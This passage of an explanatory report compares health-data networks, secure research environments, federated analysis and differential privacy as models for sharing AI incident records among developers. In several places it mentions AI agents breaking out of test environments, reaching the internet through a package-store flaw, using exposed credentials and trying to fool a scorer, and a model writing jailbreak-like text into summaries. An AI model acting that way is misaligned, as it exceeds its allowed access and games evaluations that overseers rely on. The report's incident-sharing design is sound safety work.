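The third network began in 2020 as the National COVID Cohort Collaborative. Hospitals sent copies of patient records to a central store run by the National Center for Advancing Translational Sciences (NCATS), part of the US National Institutes of Health. The network is now called the National Clinical Cohort Collaborative and is expanding to other diseases.

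N3C relies on two contracts. A hospital signs a data transfer agreement, which lets NCATS hold and share its records under set conditions. A researcher's institution signs a data use agreement, which binds the people who analyze the records. An institution can get access without contributing data, according to NCATS's *National Clinical Cohort Collaborative (N3C)* (2025).

By September 2021 the store held records of 7.6 million people from 64 organizations, according to Nextgov's *How NIH’s Research-Driving, Centralized Hub for COVID-19 Patient Data is Evolving* (2021). Sidky's *National Clinical Cohort Collaborative* (2025) reports that 96 institutions eventually signed the original transfer agreement, but only 76 signed the extension. Access is free for approved researchers. The government covers the costs, including one software contract worth up to $59.5 million over two years, according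 to ITPro's *NIH renews COVID research contract with Palantir*.

Keeping the data in one place made detailed studies easier. In 2022 Jing Sun and colleagues used the records of 664,722 vaccinated patients to see who still caught COVID. People with organ transplants caught it at 2.16 times the rate of people with healthy immune systems (95% confidence interval 1.96 to 2.38).

It also meant everything could go offline at once. On September 27, 2025, N3C shut down while its parent department renegotiated payment terms for its technology platforms. NCATS's *N3C Getting Restarted Guide* (2026) says the pause had nothing to do with N3C's conduct and that the data stayed secure. But apart from a brief reopening in December, researchers were locked out until March 2, 2026, the date given in Case Western Reserve University's *N3C Platform has Officially Reopened*. They then had to reapply and rebuild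 their projects, and they lost access to more than 190 older versions of the data.

The COVID collection has been frozen since October 2025. For the broader collection, NCATS's *National Clinical Cohort Collaborative (N3C) Community Forum* (2026) lists only five signed transfer agreements. NCATS is also splitting the system between two contractors, one to process the raw records and one to run the facility where researchers analyze them. A Sentinel-style network could also lose its coordinator, but each insurer would still have its own records and could keep using them.

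### A study request from start to finish

N3C is phasing in a new approval process, which NCATS's *N3C Community Forum* (2026) described in April. Suppose a professor wants to know whether people with chronic kidney disease do worse on a certain drug.

1. The professor's university signs a data use agreement. The professor submits a request, and a designated official at the university approves it. Students can join the project but can't apply themselves.
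2. The request includes ethics paperwork, the level of detail needed, and a "computable phenotype", a set of rules that lets a computer pick out the right patients. Here it might be two poor kidney test results at least three months apart.
3. Other researchers can comment informally on the request.
4. Hospitals that have chosen to review individual studies get 30 days to opt out. N3C treats silence as approval.
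5. A data access committee of federal staff makes the final decision. It checks the ethics paperwork, any limits the hospitals have set, and whether the phenotype fits the question.
6. N3C gathers the matching records and opens a workspace for the team inside a secure facility. The team can't take individual records out.
7. When the analysis is finished, reviewers check the results. Only aggregate figures can leave.
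8. The team publishes its findings and returns its methods and code to the N3C community. Access lasts one year, and the committee can renew it twice.

In 2025 Sidky estimated that a six-hospital study could start in five weeks this way, compared with 13 months if the hospitals negotiated their own contracts. Five weeks looks optimistic, since the 30-day opt-out period alone could take up most of that time. Still, most of the time saved comes from signing one standard contract in advance, which would help AI developers too.

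Step 4 applies only to some hospitals because N3C lets each one choose how much control to keep. According to NCATS's *N3C Community Forum* (2026) slides from January, a hospital can leave every decision to the access committee, set standing limits on certain kinds of use, or review each study itself. More control means more work for the hospital, and if silence did not count as approval by default, one busy office could hold up a study involving dozens of hospitals.

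The draft code of conduct that NCATS presented in July also protects the contributors. Researchers may not try to identify any patient or the institution that supplied a record. Anyone who breaks the rules loses access immediately, and NCATS may tell their employer.

### What a common data model costs and what it loses

These networks need a common data model to run one query everywhere. Hospitals use different codes for the same illness and different units for the same blood test. Someone who knows the local records has to match each code to the shared vocabulary, check the result, and repeat the work whenever the records or the model change. N3C accepted data in four formats and converted it all to OMOP, and it still has five data engineers building its processing systems. Sidky estimated that cleaning and converting the data separately would take about three of the six-hospital study's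 13 months.

Conversion also loses information. If a hospital has separate codes for two forms of a disease and the shared vocabulary has only one, researchers can no longer tell the two forms apart. Free text causes more trouble. When the FDA studied hospital patients with COVID, billing data identified those on mechanical ventilators well enough, but nurses' notes were better at showing who had received extra oxygen. A model built only from billing codes would have missed some of the patients who received oxygen.

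Some details are missing even before conversion. Sentinel relies mostly on insurance claims, which are created for billing. Between 2022 and 2024 the FDA found that its main system could not assess 134 safety concerns, partly because claims contain so little clinical detail. To help fill the gap, Sentinel added a smaller collection of hospital records linked to claims. Sentinel is known for leaving data where it is, but it needed to see some original records, so for this collection it chose partners that could share raw data under data use agreements.

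Investigators sometimes also have to check individual patients' histories. A Sentinel search for unexpected side effects of erenumab, a migraine drug, raised an alert for "other specified cerebrovascular disease", a category too vague to act on. Reviewers looked at the histories of the patients behind the alert and thought the drug was an unlikely cause.

### Fields for an AI incident model

AI developers would need a format of their own, and they would probably argue about most of it. A first version might look like this:

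| Field | What it would record | Likely disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The limit that the system broke or nearly broke | The same action may break one company's rules and be normal at another |
| Count | Number of agents and runs involved, with links to related events | Whether 700 agents attacking together are one incident or 700 |
| Model | Model family, version and release stage | Exact versions could reveal unreleased products |
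| Setting | Test, internal use or deployment; tools, network access and active safeguards | How much of a private test environment to describe |
| Cause | Setup error, model behavior, outside attacker, or a combination | Companies may prefer to blame the setup |
| Detection | Who noticed, how, and how long it took | Whether the clock starts at the first alert or when someone understands it |
| Harm | Who was affected and how badly | Whether unauthorized access is harm if nothing was damaged |
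| Fix | What changed and whether it worked | Whether to list fixes that failed |
| Comparable runs | How many similar runs ended safely | What counts as similar |
| Evidence | Where the developer keeps the transcript | Who may ask to see it |

The "cause" field would be the hardest to fill in honestly. Anthropic's break-ins began with a setup error, but the model stopped on its own in one of the six runs, so its behavior mattered too. A form that allowed only one cause would hide this, so developers should be able to list several and be asked to give evidence for each.

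The form would also leave out much of what made the Hugging Face break-in useful to study. "Unauthorized access, caused by a flaw in a package store" is accurate, but it omits that the agents were trying to fool a scorer that didn't exist. Nobody would have thought to create a field for that beforehand. Developers could use the form to find similar incidents, but they would need the transcripts to understand them. They could also start with a few fields and add more as new kinds of failure appear, which would take less work than trying to agree on everything first.

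### The collapse of care.data

Good contracts and a shared format are no help if the people in the records don't trust the project. In 2013, NHS England, which oversees the public health service in England, launched care.data, a program meant to combine family doctors' records with hospital and social care data in a central database.

Patients initially had no right to opt out of NHS England's care.data program. Its advisory group began work two months after the launch, according to Understanding Patient Data's *New national data opt-out just care.data all over again*, written by a member of that group. NHS England halted the program in 2014 after heavy criticism from doctors' organizations, according to SC Magazine's *NHS England single patient database scrapped*.

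By then patients could opt out, and about 700,000 people asked the national data center not to pass on their information. The center should have acted on these requests immediately but disregarded them until April 2016, according to The Conversation's *Care.data has been scrapped but your health data could still be shared*. NHS England closed the program that July, after a review by Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian. The planned transfer of family doctors' records had never taken place.

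Few people seem to have objected to using patient data to improve care. According to ITPro's *NHS axes care.data scheme*, Caldicott's review found support for the idea but little public understanding of the program. The adviser from Understanding Patient Data blames poor communication, an unclear opt-out and weak governance. Presser, Hruskova and colleagues, in *Care.data and access to UK health records*, also blame inadequate protection of patients' anonymity and call for strong oversight of who can buy patient data.

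Not every network needs each person's permission in advance. England replaced care.data with another opt-out, this time a single national one, and its advisory group was in place a year before launch. But a custodian shouldn't offer a choice until it can carry it out. If an AI company told users that they could keep their conversations out of a shared database, from the first day it would need a way to find and exclude those conversations.

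### When the records belong to companies

An AI consortium would hold records about companies' products, but comparing a company to a patient is a weak argument for giving it the same right to refuse. Medical privacy protects patients, who have little power over the institutions that use their data. A developer's secrecy can protect real trade secrets and dangerous technical details, but it can also protect the company from embarrassment.

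An AI developer would also hold the evidence about its own product, whereas the insurers that hold Sentinel's data are little harmed by a bad result because other companies make the drugs. The developer would know roughly what a study was going to find, so if it could veto each study, it could block the ones that mattered most.

N3C's standing limits would suit AI developers better than a veto. A developer could declare in advance, for example, that nobody may use its records to train a competing model, or that certain biological details must stay out of shared data. An access committee independent of the developers would apply those limits to each request. A developer could still object to a particular study, but it would have to give a reason, and the committee would decide. Companies would give up some control, and a few might refuse to join, but the consortium would be of little use if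 each member could block any awkward question.

Even a developer that is willing to share can't consent on behalf of everyone in its records. AI transcripts contain personal data because users paste in medical results, work emails and other people's names. Agents can collect more by opening files and inboxes. In the invented incident in the first section, the transcript might include some of the 1,300 customer entries that the model overwrote. Those customers never dealt with the AI developer and have no practical way to object.

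Removing personal data helps, but it can damage the evidence. If an agent found a password in one file and used it on another machine, deleting both copies would hide the connection. Replacing both with the same placeholder, such as "password 1", would preserve it. Names and email addresses could be handled the same way, though someone would still have to check for details that identify a person indirectly.

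Developers could avoid much of this by starting with records of their own tests, where the "customers" are usually fictional. Even those records need checking, since OpenAI's agents used login credentials that real Hugging Face users had left exposed. Records from deployed products could come later, once the access committee includes people who represent users and can reject a study on their behalf.

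## Trusted research environments: analysis without taking a copy

N3C's secure workspaces are an example of a trusted research environment. The older method was to send approved researchers a copy of the data and have them sign a contract. This costs little, but the custodian can't see what happens to the copy. British health research made trusted research environments its preferred model around 2020, according to Health Data Research UK's *Trusted Research* (2020).

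### The Five Safes

Most British environments follow a checklist called the Five Safes, which grew out of work at the Office for National Statistics in the early 2000s. The questions below paraphrase the Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* (2023).

| Safe | Question | Example of a control |
|---|---|---|
| People | Do the researchers know how to protect the data? | They pass a training course before getting an account |
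| Projects | Is this a lawful and worthwhile use of the data? | The data's owner approves each project |
| Settings | Do technical controls limit access? | Analysts work on a remote desktop with no downloads |
| Data | Could someone identify a person in the records? | Staff replace names with codes and remove free-text notes |
| Outputs | Could the results reveal anything about a person? | Staff check every table before it leaves |

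A custodian has to judge the five together, because strict control of one can make up for loose control of another. Five Safes, a website about the framework, gives the example of a file that anyone may download. The file's publisher can't control who uses it, where or why, so all the protection has to come from making the data anonymous. A trusted research environment can hold much more detailed records because it controls everything else.

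### An analyst's visit

Suppose a university analyst wants to know whether patients with severe asthma go to the hospital less often on a newer inhaler. To become accredited, the analyst takes a course on confidentiality and passes a test. The data's owner then approves the project, much as N3C's committee would.

The analyst logs in to a desktop running in a distant data center. It has statistical software and an extract of the records, with codes in place of names and only the details the project needs. The analyst can't copy and paste to their own computer, print, or browse the internet. They can still read individual rows, and could photograph the screen. Only training, the contract and the threat of losing access discourage taking photographs.

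A few weeks later, the analyst puts some tables and a graph in an output folder, with a note on how many patients each figure is based on. Staff approve them or send them back with a request to merge some categories. Staff at the University of Dundee's environment review every result, including any AI model a researcher has trained on the data (University of Dundee's *The Five Safes Framework for Trusted Research Environments (TREs)*). Models need checking because they can memorize individual records and later reproduce them.

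### How a hidden number can be recovered

Output checkers worry most about small counts. If a table shows one person in a village with a rare disease, a neighbor may be able to guess who it is and learn more about them from the rest of the table. Environments therefore hide counts below a minimum. Researchers using OpenSAFELY, an English platform for analyzing family doctors' records, typically hide counts of seven or fewer and round the others to the nearest five.

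Hiding the small number is often not enough. In this invented table, the checker has hidden one count:

| Hospital | Side effect | No side effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | hidden | 196 | 200 |
| South | 23 | 377 | 400 |
| Both | 27 | 573 | 600 |

Anyone can recover the hidden number, since 200 − 196 = 4. Hiding the 196 as well doesn't help, because the first column still gives 27 − 23 = 4. To prevent both calculations while keeping exact totals, the checker would have to hide all four inner cells, which would leave little worth publishing.

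Rounding keeps more of the table:

| Hospital | Side effect | No side effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | hidden | 195 | 200 |
| South | 25 | 375 | 400 |
| Both | 25 | 575 | 600 |

Subtraction now gives 5 along the row and 0 down the column, both wrong. But a careful reader can still work out a range. A rounded 25 stands for anything from 23 to 27, so the column limits the hidden count to at most 27 − 23 = 4 patients. By the same reasoning, the row puts it at 198 − 197 = 1 or more. A range of 1 to 4 may or may not be wide enough to protect the patients.

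The same subtraction works across separate results. If one study reports 48 cases among all adults and another reports 45 among adults under 90, a reader can work out that three people aged 90 or over had the condition. A checker who looks only at the latest table will miss this, so someone has to track what earlier studies released. This is one reason output checking is slow and hard to automate.

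### OpenSAFELY: code that runs on records nobody sees

OpenSAFELY goes further by keeping researchers away from the real records altogether. The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford built it with partners in 2020 to study COVID. The records stay in the data centers of the companies that supply doctors' record systems, which together cover about 58 million people in England.

In OpenSAFELY, a researcher writes the analysis code using randomly generated dummy data with the same structure as the real records. Once the code runs without errors, OpenSAFELY packages it and sends it to the environment that holds the real data, which the researcher never enters. Summary tables and error logs appear in Airlock, a separate viewing tool described in the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY booklet 2024* (2024), and staff check the results before release.

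Every run, including failed ones, also goes into a public log. OpenSAFELY's *Event log* shows, for example, that a named researcher at the University of Bristol started a study of respiratory illness after COVID on September 12, 2025, and that 836 of its 896 jobs had finished when the page was saved. Anyone can read the code, so a researcher approved to study asthma who looked up something else would leave public evidence of it.

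Within months of the platform's start, Elizabeth Williamson and colleagues published its best-known study in Nature in 2020. They linked the records of 17,278,392 adults to 10,926 COVID-related deaths. Men died at 1.59 times the rate of women (95% confidence interval 1.53 to 1.65). After adjustment for other illnesses and poverty, Black patients died at 1.48 times the rate of white patients (1.29 to 1.69) and South Asian patients at 1.45 times (1.32 to 1.58). About a quarter of the records had no ethnicity, and the study couldn't establish why the rates differed. But it gave doctors large, precise comparisons during the first wave, without any researcher downloading a patient's record.

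The method suits questions that a researcher can state in advance. Dummy data won't contain the unexpected entries found in real records, and a researcher who gets a strange result can't open a few files to see what happened.

It also does not make approval quick. NHS England has to consult two doctors' organizations and its own data advisory group on each study, according to *OpenSAFELY data extraction*, a notice for family doctors. In 2026 the platform opened to research on any health question, and the University of Oxford told applicants to expect decisions by May 31. NHS England's *PAG minutes 11 August 2026* (2026) show an advisory group still considering applications from the University of Nottingham and a London council. If those applications belonged to the same round, the decisions were at least ten weeks late.

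### UK Biobank's missing check

UK Biobank shows what can happen when an environment controls everything except its outputs. The charity holds health data and biological samples from 500,000 volunteers. From 2012 it let approved researchers download records with names removed, under a contract that required them to delete their copies when the project ended. In 2024 it moved nearly all new work to an online platform.

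On April 14, 2026, an anonymous researcher emailed to warn that UK Biobank data was for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace. UK Biobank (2026) reports finding more than 160 listings that mentioned the charity or similar projects. Most offered consulting or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer participants' records, and one of those described data on all 500,000.

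The platform blocked downloads of the original files but let researchers export their own results, and nobody checked that the exported files were actually results. UK Biobank believes that the people involved modified the records to pass as analysis, then exported them. At two hospitals, the lead researchers said that someone not registered on the project had used a colleague's login.

UK Biobank already nominally followed the Five Safes, but it counted its contract with researchers as the safe setting and its review of their publications as the check on outputs. Reading a published paper can't reveal whether someone also took the underlying records. UK Biobank knew about this gap. In 2025 it had agreed with NHS England and the government to keep family doctors' records off the platform until it had an output check, but it continued to offer its other data without one.

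The reason was mostly cost. UK Biobank estimated that checking outputs by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it was buying an automated system instead. It closed the platform on April 23 at the government's request, which stopped analyses midway and locked out researchers around the world. UK Biobank emailed 28,582 of them. Some reported missing thesis deadlines.

UK Biobank first expected to reopen in early May. In *UKB-RAP*, a message to researchers, chief executive Collins (2026) later announced a phased return from September, initially with no downloads of results. Limited manual checking would follow later in the year and automated checking by early 2027, though the schedule in the charity's own report gives April to June 2027 for finishing the automated checker. On October 22 Collins announced that an outside security company had confirmed the platform met security requirements,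 but as of November 13 approval was still pending from the government and the bodies that supply health data, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). The University of Manchester has scheduled a meeting on the staged reopening for December 16 (*UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting*, 2026).

A new airlock can't recover data that has already been downloaded. About 1,500 institutions downloaded data under the old rules, and about 700 have not confirmed that they deleted it. Researchers have also accidentally posted records online, usually by publishing code with data attached. UK Biobank had a contractor monitoring the internet for leaks, but the listings were found only after a tip-off.

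The known harm is limited so far. UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data, although its own contractor obtained an extract from one seller. It knows of no case in which someone identified a participant without that participant's help. By late May, 158 people had confirmed they were withdrawing. These findings come from a committee of UK Biobank's own board. The committee's secretary was the charity's top lawyer, who was also one of the executives it interviewed. The committee acknowledges relying heavily on the hospitals' accounts, which it had little chance to verify. The privacy campaign group medConfidential dismisses the review as neither comprehensive nor forensic in *Biobank's assurances get broken yet again*.

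In July the UK government issued guidance on genomic data that focuses on the Five Safes (Progress Educational Trust, *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations*, 2026). The guidance will help only if custodians have to show which control they use for each of the five. *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures* (Inoue, 2026) draws a broader lesson from the UK Biobank case, that custodians need to keep overseeing how people use data after approving access. UK Biobank had checked researchers and their projects at the start, but the people who later used the data were sometimes not the ones it had checked.

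### The European Health Data Space

The European Union is making secure environments a legal requirement. Its European Health Data Space, a regulation that entered into force in March 2025, lets researchers apply for health records across the EU. Each country sets up a health data access body, which issues permits and provides the records in a "secure processing environment". Researchers can download only non-personal data, such as anonymous statistics, and the environment must keep logs of who accessed it for at least a year.

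The European Commission has until March 2027 to set the detailed technical requirements. Most of the rules on research use apply from March 2029, and those for genomic data and some other categories from March 2031. Access may still be slow after that, because an access body has three months to decide on an application and can take three more. The organization holding the records then normally has up to three months to supply them.

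The regulation also covers companies' data. A company can't withhold health data simply by calling it a trade secret. The company tells the access body which parts are sensitive, and the access body decides how to protect them, or refuses access if it can't protect them. The access body is close to the independent committee that an AI consortium would need, except that EU law compels the companies to take part.

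### A secure environment for AI transcripts

AI developers could put incident transcripts in a trusted research environment, but they would have to change most of the controls.

Choosing safe people would be awkward because many of the people who best understand the transcripts work for rival developers. Academics, government testers and staff of outside evaluators, some of whom already work inside the companies, would be easier to approve. They would need logins that are harder to share than a password, perhaps with a fingerprint check, given how outsiders got into UK Biobank's platform.

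Analysts would also want to use AI models to read some of the transcripts, as the Hugging Face investigators did. The model would have to run on the environment's own computers, because otherwise the transcripts would go to the company that supplied it. It might also follow working jailbreaks that appear in the transcripts. OpenAI has already found a model writing jailbreak-like instructions into summaries of its own work. Health environments rarely have to deal with records that contain instructions their analysis software might follow.

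The "safe projects" requirement would probably be the easiest to apply, because a committee could tell most safety requests from commercial ones. For example, asking how often agents look for another way onto the internet after a block has an obvious safety use, while asking which company's agent finishes coding tasks fastest mainly helps competitors.

A safe setting would protect AI incident data less than it protects health records. A remote desktop prevents bulk copying, and nobody can memorize half a million patient records, but a jailbreak may be only three sentences long, short enough for an analyst to remember. The environment would have to limit who can see the most dangerous passages, or replace them with descriptions for most analysts.

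Transcripts would never count as safe data by the usual health standard. UK LLC, which links records from long-running British health studies, admits no free-text fields that could include personal details (UK LLC's *The Five Safes Framework*), and a transcript is almost entirely free text. Staff could replace names and passwords with placeholders, but they couldn't remove the attack method without removing what the analyst needs to study. Stricter controls on people and settings would have to compensate for the risk that remains in the data.

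Safe outputs would be the hardest to achieve. In health research, the useful result is usually a statistic about many people, and the sensitive part is the individual record, so a checker can release the statistic and withhold the records. With AI incidents, the useful result may be a single record. For example, other developers need to know that "agents used a flaw in the package store to reach the internet", but a description detailed enough for them to act on would also serve as instructions for repeating the incident. Rounding doesn't solve this problem. Even for ordinary counts, hiding small numbers gives little protection when only six large developers contribute.

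The environment could handle counting incidents separately from explaining them, and OpenSAFELY's method would work well for the counting. Developers would publish made-up transcripts, researchers would write code to find, say, attempts to falsify a log, and the environment would run that code on the real transcripts. A public record of these runs would show outsiders how much the companies' data was being used, which the Frontier Model Forum has never disclosed. The code would still miss kinds of failure nobody had thought to search for.

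For those, a few approved people would have to read the transcripts and write up what they found. A checker who knows both security and the developers' trade secrets could then clear a detailed warning for the companies at risk and a vaguer one for the public. Few people know both, and they would have to work quickly. Nine weeks passed between the first known near miss at OpenAI and the break-in at Hugging Face, so a queue like UK Biobank's or NHS England's could have held up the warning until after the attack.

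## Federated analysis: sending the question to the data

A trusted research environment protects records after a custodian has moved them into it, whereas federated analysis, which Sentinel and OHDSI use, leaves records with their holders. Once members of a network share a common data model, each can run the same query on its own records and return summary results.

Federated analysis appeals to AI developers because transcripts would stay inside the company that recorded them. The summaries that the company shares can still reveal information from the transcripts, and answering harder questions requires more summaries.

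### Adding up counts

The simplest query asks each member for a number. Suppose six AI developers want to know how often agents break out of test environments. Each reports its break-outs over the past year and its total agent-hours, where one agent running for one hour is one agent-hour. These figures are invented:

| Developer | Break-outs | Agent-hours | Break-outs per million agent-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
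| A | 4 | 900,000 | 4.4 |
| B | 2 | 600,000 | 3.3 |
| C | 0 | 150,000 | 0 |
| D | 7 | 500,000 | 14.0 |
| E | 1 | 250,000 | 4.0 |
| F | 0 | 100,000 | 0 |
| All six | 14 | 2,500,000 | 5.6 |

The pooled rate is 14 ÷ 2.5 million, or 5.6 break-outs per million agent-hours. If break-outs happen independently, the 95% confidence interval is 3.1 to 9.4. Using the 3/*n* rule, F alone could have ruled out only rates above about 30 per million.

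The coordinator needs the hours as well as the rates. A plain average of the six rates is 4.3, which is too low because it gives F's 100,000 hours the same weight as A's 900,000. Collecting the hours would also supply the count of uneventful runs that current reporting schemes leave out. Some developers might object because others could use agent-hours to estimate how much computing power they use for testing.

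### Combining estimates

Adding up can mislead when developers want to compare two things, such as runs with and without a new monitor. The company with the riskiest tests might also be the one that uses the monitor most, which would make the monitor look harmful. It is safer for each developer to make the comparison on its own runs and return two numbers: its estimate, *θ*, and the variance of that estimate, *v*, which measures how uncertain it is. The coordinator then weights each estimate by 1/*v*, so that precise estimates count for more:

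pooled *θ* = (*θ*₁/*v*₁ + *θ*₂/*v*₂ + …) ÷ (1/*v*₁ + 1/*v*₂ + …)

Medical researchers routinely use inverse-variance weighting to combine separate studies. With this method, the variance of the pooled estimate is 1 divided by the sum of the weights.

Suppose that over equal numbers of agent-hours, Developer A records 40 escape attempts with the monitor and 80 without it, while Developer B records 9 and 10. The ratios are 0.5 and 0.9. The calculation pools the logarithms of these ratios, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. The variance is roughly one over the first count plus one over the second, or 0.0375 for A and 0.211 for B, so the weights are 26.7 and 4.7. The pooled ratio is 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.39 to 0.78.

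Now suppose Developer C has no attempts with the monitor and two without. Zero has no logarithm, so C's result can't go into the formula without an adjustment, such as adding half an attempt to each count. This is a drawback for AI incidents, many of which are rare. One alternative is for each site to report how well each value on a grid of possible answers fits its data, which works even when a count is zero. *Enabling the analysis of patient-level data across jurisdictions for research use* compared this "federated likelihood" method with ordinary meta-analysis on health data. The two gave similar results, though with a fine enough grid the likelihood method came slightly closer to the pooled analysis.

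Combining separate estimates works best when researchers specify the whole analysis in advance, which is hard for a complex investigation, as *Federated Time‐to‐Event Data Analysis Using Piecewise Exponential Regression in DataSHIELD* points out. If the code has a mistake, every site has to find and fix it separately.

### DataSHIELD and federated learning

DataSHIELD, free software that health researchers have been developing since 2009, lets one analyst work with all the sites at once. The analyst types a command, and every site runs it and returns a summary within the same session.

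This makes more complicated models possible. The six developers might want to know which features of a run predict an escape attempt, such as an impossible task or a missing monitor. A regression gives each feature a coefficient, and the network can fit one without pooling any records:

1. The coordinator sends every site the same starting guess for the coefficients, *β*.
2. Each site works out how its own records would change that guess. It returns a score vector, *s*, which gives the direction of the change, and an information matrix, *I*, which reflects how much evidence the records provide.
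3. The coordinator adds up what it receives and calculates a better guess: new *β* = old *β* + (sum of *I*)⁻¹ × (sum of *s*).
4. The sites repeat the process with the new guess until it stops changing.

Each record contributes separately to these sums, so the total is the same whether the coordinator adds them up site by site or all together. As Avraam, Wilson and colleagues (2025) explain in *DataSHIELD*, the answer is therefore in most cases mathematically identical to the one from pooled data.

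Each custodian decides what its server will release. By default, DataSHIELD withholds a table if any non-empty cell covers fewer than three records, and it won't fit a model with more than about one coefficient for every three records. Analysts can see these limits but can't change them, and the custodian logs every command. The three-record minimum would block the break-out counts from B and E in the example above. Custodians can lower that minimum to one when they study rare diseases, and AI developers would probably have to do the same.

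Federated learning uses a similar loop to train a machine-learning model. The coordinator sends the model to each site, which trains it briefly on its own data and returns an update (the changes to the model's weights). The coordinator then averages the updates and sends out the improved model. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) describes a large system of this kind at Google. AI developers could use the method to train a detector for falsified logs without showing each other any transcripts.

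### How close federated results come to pooled ones

The most recent comparison is *Concordance and validity of federated versus centralized analyses in treatment-resistant depression* (Saciuk, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The study split the records of 7,272 patients from one Israeli health insurer into two "sites", Greater Tel Aviv and the rest of the country. It then looked for risk factors for depression that doesn't respond to treatment, once with the sites kept apart and once with all the records together.

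Each analysis started with 57 possible risk factors and kept 24, of which 23 were the same in both. For those 23, the coefficients differed by less than 0.01 on average, and the confidence intervals overlapped by an average of 99.1%. The federated analysis also found things that one site would have missed. For example, patients with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, were less likely to develop resistant depression, but the Tel Aviv records alone were too few to establish that.

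The study is good evidence that the arithmetic works but weaker evidence about real networks, because both "sites" came from a single insurer that had recorded everything in the same way. Several of the researchers work for the drug company Merck, which has an interest in easier access to health data, though the mathematics predicts the close match anyway. Federated analysis also reproduces the weaknesses of the pooled version, and here both models were only modestly good at predicting who would develop resistant depression.

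### Secure aggregation

In all these methods, the coordinator sees what each member sends. In the six-developer example, the coordinator would learn that agents break out at D four times as often as at the other five companies combined, and D might not join if that were the case.

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that reveals the sum of the members' figures but no single member's figure. *DisAgg* (2026) traces the first practical version to work by Bonawitz and colleagues in 2017. Two members agree on a random number, called a mask, that nobody else knows. One adds it to its figure and the other subtracts it from its own, so the mask cancels out when the coordinator sums the results.

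To keep the example short, each developer shares masks only with its neighbors in a circle: A with B, B with C, and so on until F shares one with A. The masks are 412, 87, 655, 930, 268 and 541. The developers keep every result between 0 and 999 by adding or subtracting 1,000 when needed.

| Developer | Break-outs | Mask added | Mask subtracted | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 412 | 541 | 875 |
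| B | 2 | 87 | 412 | 677 |
| C | 0 | 655 | 87 | 568 |
| D | 7 | 930 | 655 | 282 |
| E | 1 | 268 | 930 | 339 |
| F | 0 | 541 | 268 | 273 |
| Sum | 14 | 2,893 | 2,893 | 3,014 |

The coordinator sees only the last column, which adds up to 3,014. The last three digits, 014, give the answer, 14. The coordinator learns nothing about D's count from 282 alone, because with a different mask 282 could stand for any count from 0 to 999.

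The developers then do the same for agent-hours, in thousands, with new masks and a range of 0 to 9,999. They send 1,363, 4,884, 8,017, 6,077, 8,441 and 3,718. The sum is 32,500, and its last four digits give 2,500 thousand, or 2.5 million, agent-hours. Dividing 14 by 2.5 million gives 5.6 per million agent-hours, as before.

In the circle, B and D together know both of C's masks, so they could work out C's count if the coordinator showed them the number C had sent. In the 2017 protocol, every pair of members shares a mask, so all five other companies would have to collude with the coordinator to uncover one company's count. Networks with thousands of members use fewer pairs to reduce communication, but six companies could easily manage the 15 masks they would need.

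If a member drops out halfway, the total will be wrong. For example, if F goes offline after agreeing on its masks, the other five numbers add up to 2,741, and the network appears to have had 741 break-outs. The full protocol lets the remaining members reconstruct the missing masks together. It also gives each member an extra private mask, so that its figure stays hidden if it was only slow to reply (*LightSecAgg* (2021)). Six companies producing a quarterly figure could do without these additions and simply start again.

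### When a member leaves

Suppose D quits the network and the other five rerun the calculation for the same year. The totals fall from 14 break-outs to 7 and from 2.5 million agent-hours to 2 million. Anyone who saw both results can subtract to learn that D had 7 break-outs in 500,000 agent-hours.

Even when the masks work perfectly, secure aggregation protects figures only within a single round. It doesn't stop anyone from comparing rounds, as *Securing Secure Aggregation* (2021) explains. Hiding the list of who took part in each round may not be enough either. *Gradient Disaggregation* (2021) showed that an attacker who observes many rounds of federated learning, and knows how often each member takes part, can work out who was in which round and then recover individual updates.

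Even if nobody leaves, each member can subtract its own count from the total. D, for example, can work out that the other five had seven break-outs between them. The network could at least refuse to recalculate an old period with a different set of members, which would prevent the exact subtraction above. If the next figure covers a new period, the change in the total reflects both D's departure and whatever happened at the other companies.

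### Differential privacy

Another defense is to add random noise to the total before releasing it. Differential privacy is a precise way of deciding how much. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, an updated version of a 2006 paper, start from two datasets, *x* and *x′*, that are identical except that one contains a single extra record. A method *M* for producing results is *ε*-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

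Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *S*]

Adding or removing one record can't change the probability of any result by more than a factor of e^*ε*. A smaller *ε* means stronger protection. At *ε* = 0.5 the factor is about 1.65, so someone who sees the result learns little about whether a particular record was included.

The noise has to be scaled to the most that one record can change the answer, which is 1 for a count. The standard choice is a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero, with a scale of 1/*ε*. At *ε* = 0.5, the scale is 2 and the standard deviation is about 2.8. The noise stays within 6 of zero about 95% of the time, so the developers' count of 14 break-outs would usually be reported as between 8 and 20. The same noise would make little difference to a count of 1,400.

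This works only if the developers agree on what counts as one record. If a mass break-out by 700 agents counts as 700 records, hiding that event takes 700 times as much noise as it would if it counted as one.

Enough noise to protect each record is also far from enough to protect a company. If the network releases noisy totals before and after D leaves, the difference between them is still 7 on average, with a standard deviation of 4. Hiding D's whole contribution would take much more noise, which is a serious problem in a group of six.

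Each further answer weakens the protection. Dwork and colleagues show that the *ε* values add up, so four reports drawing on the same records at *ε* = 0.5 amount to *ε* = 2. A network has to set a limit on the total, called a "privacy budget", and stop answering questions about those records once it reaches that limit. The US Census Bureau and large technology companies use differential privacy successfully, according to NIST, the US standards agency, but they have far more records.

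*Federated Analysis With Differential Privacy in Oncology Research* (Ryffel, Créquit and colleagues, 2025) used DataSHIELD to study 149 lung cancer patients treated at three French hospitals before and after the first wave of COVID. Values of *ε* near 1 made the results unusable, so the researchers settled on 5 for simple statistics and 60 for some statistical tests. At 60, the factor e^*ε* is more than 10²⁶, so the formal privacy guarantee means almost nothing.

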